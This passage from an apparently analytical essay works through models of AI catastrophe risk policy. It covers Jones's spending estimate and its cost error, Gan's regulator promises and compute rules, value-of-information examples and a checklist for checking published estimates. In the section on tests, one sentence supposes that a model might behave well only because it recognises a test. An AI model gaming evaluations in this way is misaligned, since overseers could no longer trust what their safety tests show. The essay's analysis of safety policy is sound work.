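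This also affects how an analyst should read experts' answers. In the example, the average hazard falls from 7.5 percent a month in the first year to 5.4 percent over the next two years and then 4.4 percent over the following seven, although neither possible yield ever changes. An expert whose answers show a falling yield may expect research to get harder, or may not know how productive it is. The interviewer has to ask which, because if the expert doesn't know, early results would reveal how productive research will be later.

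### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts distributions like these through an economic model. Society faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years and can spend money beforehand to reduce it. The risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx),

where x is spending per person, N is the number of people, δ₀ is the risk without spending, and φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove. This is an exponential decline with an irreducible part, like one of the curves above, except that it applies to probability instead of cumulative hazard.

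Nobody has measured the effectiveness parameter α, so Jones bases it on a quantity people can debate, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on reducing it. The table shows the baseline value of this fraction and the other main inputs. In the simulations, every value within a range is equally likely.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
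|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

At the baseline, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year. Changing one input at a time gives results from 5.9 percent, when spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, when a future generation also counts. Across 10 million random combinations of inputs, the average is 8.1 percent. The best amount is zero in a third of the combinations and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent.

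The 8.1 percent figure is an average of the best spending amounts for each combination of parameters, each calculated as if society knew that combination was the true one. A government that has to choose without knowing the true parameters should instead average the payoff of each spending amount across the combinations, then pick the amount with the highest average. In Jones's equations, with the period fixed at ten years, this gives about 12 percent. The result is higher because combinations in which spending does a lot of good count for more in the average payoff.

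However, all of these shares are too high because the equations in the March 2025 draft include ten years of the spending's effect but only one year of its cost. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person at the annual GDP of $85,000 a person that Jones uses. In the baseline, this spending lowers the risk of extinction from 1 to 0.67 percent, which is worth only $33,000 a person at $10 million a life.

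If the full cost is counted, the best baseline amount is zero, because the first dollar spent saves lives worth about 42 cents. Some spending becomes worthwhile when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. The best amount is 8.3 percent of GDP at a risk of 5 percent, and 15.8 percent at a risk of 10 percent. Those two risks are the medians from the survey of AI researchers, so large spending is still justified for anyone who accepts them, but a 1 percent risk doesn't justify it. Jones still concludes, in the abstract of the chapter published later, that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios.

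The range for effectiveness is also a guess. A reader responding to the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* asked how much risk reduction Jones assumed per dollar, and worried that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than good. In Jones's function, more spending can never raise the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead calculates the most society would pay each year to be certain of avoiding catastrophe, which is at least 10 percent of consumption when the risk is about 1 percent. That figure doesn't show whether any amount of spending could buy such certainty. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

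### Promises that have to hold in the worst case

Jones's government can accept a bad outcome in some cases if the average is good, but a regulator that makes a promise needs it to hold for every parameter value it can't rule out. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan studies a regulator that makes two promises before it knows how productive safety research is. The first is that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling of 4.9 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead.

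The two promises conflict when safety research is slow. Without any safety knowledge, operating the last model of the takeoff period would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. To bring the hazard down to the ceiling, the stock of safety knowledge has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. A lab that put all its compute into safety would learn 2.74 times as fast as usual, or 0.236 a month at the fitted yield, so it would need at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for a full-speed takeoff and 12 for the delay. If the yield is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, of its fitted value, no rule can keep both promises.

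This minimum is generous, because a lab that spends everything on safety for 30 months never develops the last model. Gan then finds a simple policy that works in practice. The lab puts all of its compute into safety research for the first 12 months, then follows the full-speed path, reaching every level of capability exactly one year late. Because its compute quadruples in those 12 months, the lab can follow that path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and it puts the other seven eighths into safety.

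If productivity is 0.69 times the fitted value, the stock of knowledge grows by 1.96 in the first year and by 2.78 in the next 18 months. The total of 4.74 is just enough. The amount needed is 4.74 rather than 4.05 because training the last model doubles the hazard from operating it, and halving the hazard again takes another 0.69 units of knowledge. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, we can't tell from Gan's results whether any rule would work. These two limits correspond to yields of about 0.049 and 0.060 a month. The yield of 0.025 implied by Greenblatt's plans would be far too low.

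A best guess of productivity would mislead this regulator. If productivity is equally likely to be half or 1.5 times the fitted value, the average is 1 times the fitted value, well above 0.69. But in the low case, the policy's hazard reaches 18 percent a month at the end of takeoff, almost four times the ceiling.

The choice between averages and worst cases can also change which policy looks best. The table uses Gan's results for three rules, each adjusted to delay development by at most a year. Compute floors reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, leaving about 8 percent for capability research. The pause stops capability research for 12 months and moves its compute to safety. The ceiling slows development whenever the hazard would otherwise exceed a limit. Each number shows how many percentage points the rule takes off the probability of catastrophe, which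 is 75 percent at full speed. The average treats the four yields as equally likely.

| Rule | Quarter of fitted yield | Half | Fitted yield | 1.5 times | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 15.3 | 34.7 | 58.6 | 68.1 | 44.2 | 15.3 |
| Pause with safety research | 20.8 | 35.0 | 54.8 | 65.5 | 44.0 | 20.8 |
| Risk ceiling | −24.5 | −20.8 | 10.5 | 60.1 | 6.3 | −24.5 |

The floors and the pause are practically tied on average, but the pause is better by 5.5 points in the worst case. The ceiling is the most sensitive to the research yield. At low yields it raises the risk, because the lab has to develop very slowly to stay under the ceiling, and a moderate hazard over many extra months can add up to more risk than a high hazard over a few.

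A weakness of planning for the worst case is that the answer depends on what the analyst considers plausible. If research might achieve nothing, the floors raise the risk by 5.4 points, because the lab spends longer operating dangerous models. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the lab later passes through the most dangerous levels faster.

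Caution also reduces the value customers get from AI services. A regulator that has to allow for a productivity of 0.69 needs a policy that takes away 13 percent of that value over five years, including all of it in the first two. If the regulator could rule out productivities below the fitted value, a policy of the same kind could take away as little as 4.1 percent. Evidence about the yield is therefore valuable to customers even if it doesn't change the promise.

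### What a test is worth

An example shows how to calculate the value of information. A regulator thinks there is a 60 percent chance that safety research is productive enough for development to proceed. Proceeding causes no loss if the research is productive enough and a loss of 10 units if it isn't. Waiting causes a loss of 3 units either way.

Proceeding has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, while waiting has a loss of 3, so without more information the regulator should wait. A regulator that could learn the truth first would proceed if productivity was sufficient and wait otherwise, for an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Perfect information is therefore worth 3 − 1.2 = 1.8.

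Real tests make mistakes, so suppose one gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is true. It indicates sufficient productivity with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. After that result, the chance that productivity is insufficient is 0.08/0.56, or 14 percent, so the regulator should proceed, with an expected loss of 1.43 instead of the 3 from waiting. After the opposite result, the regulator should wait. The expected loss with the test is 0.56 × 1.43 + 0.44 × 3 = 2.12, so the test is worth 3 − 2.12 = 0.88. The regulator should skip it if the loss from running it, including any delay, is larger than that. A test that is right less than 61 percent of the time is worth nothing here, because the regulator would wait whatever the result.

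The value also depends on what the regulator believes beforehand.

| Chance that productivity is sufficient | Best choice without a test | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of the 80 percent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Wait | 0.9 | 0 |
| 60% | Wait | 1.8 | 0.88 |
| 70% | Either | 2.1 | 1.26 |
| 90% | Proceed | 0.7 | 0.02 |

Information is most valuable when the choice is close. At 30 percent, even a favorable result would leave the regulator too worried to proceed, and at 90 percent, an unfavorable result would barely be enough to make it wait. Repeating the test helps only if the errors are at least partly independent, and a model that behaved well because it recognized the test would probably recognize it again.

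This measure can rank research questions very differently than the swing in a model's output does. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan considers a regulator that must fix compute shares without knowing which of 13 versions of the safety technology is true. Its regret is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than it would be if the regulator knew the true version. In one case, with a limit on the services customers can lose, the best fixed rule has a worst-case regret of 5.9 percentage points. Learning whether safety research also speeds up capability would cut that to zero, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

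Varying the safety yield produces one of the largest swings in racing risk, but a lower yield makes all of these rules more dangerous without much changing their order, so the regulator would choose almost the same one. Spillover, by contrast, changes both the loss to customers and the delay under each rule, and therefore which rules the regulator can accept. If the regulator is instead promising a risk ceiling and a deadline, the yield determines whether it can meet both. An analyst should therefore specify the decision before choosing what to measure.

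### Checking a published estimate

Five questions catch many of the errors that matter.

1. What are the units? A reader should check whether a figure is a hazard or a probability, whether it covers a month or a decade, and whether safety investment means an amount or a share. Multiplying out a total cost and a total benefit, as with Jones's $134,000 and $33,000, takes a minute and can reveal an error that millions of simulations would repeat.

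2. Where did each target come from? Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, labels every parameter as a target, an assumption, a fitted value or something the model implies. One entry is that a country trailing the leader initially gets 81.49 percent of its progress from the leader's knowledge. The label makes clear that nobody measured this, which the two decimal places might otherwise suggest. It follows from assumptions about research and from two judgments by the AI Futures Project, a six-month lag and a year to catch up. Several papers that use the same judgments don't count as independent confirmation.

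3. What did the author refit? When Gan halves the productivity of safety research and leaves everything else alone, the danger at full speed rises to 93.5 percent, and the risk ceiling lowers it to 88.1. When Gan also rescales the hazard to keep the danger at full speed at 75 percent, the same ceiling raises it by 6.6 points. The minimum productivity for keeping both promises changes as well, from 0.57 to about 0.45 of the fitted value.

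4. Does the result survive a different form? The simple policy that works from 0.69 of the fitted productivity assumes that early safety knowledge protects later models completely. If half of that knowledge loses its value during takeoff, the policy needs 1.07, which is more than the fitted productivity itself.

5. Which inputs move together? People who think alignment is hard tend to expect both a high danger and slow research. Suppose one possibility is a 90 percent danger at full speed with a yield of 0.043, and an equally likely one is a 50 percent danger with a yield of 0.129. After three years of research, the average probability of catastrophe is 20 percent. An analyst who drew the danger and the yield independently would get 14 percent.
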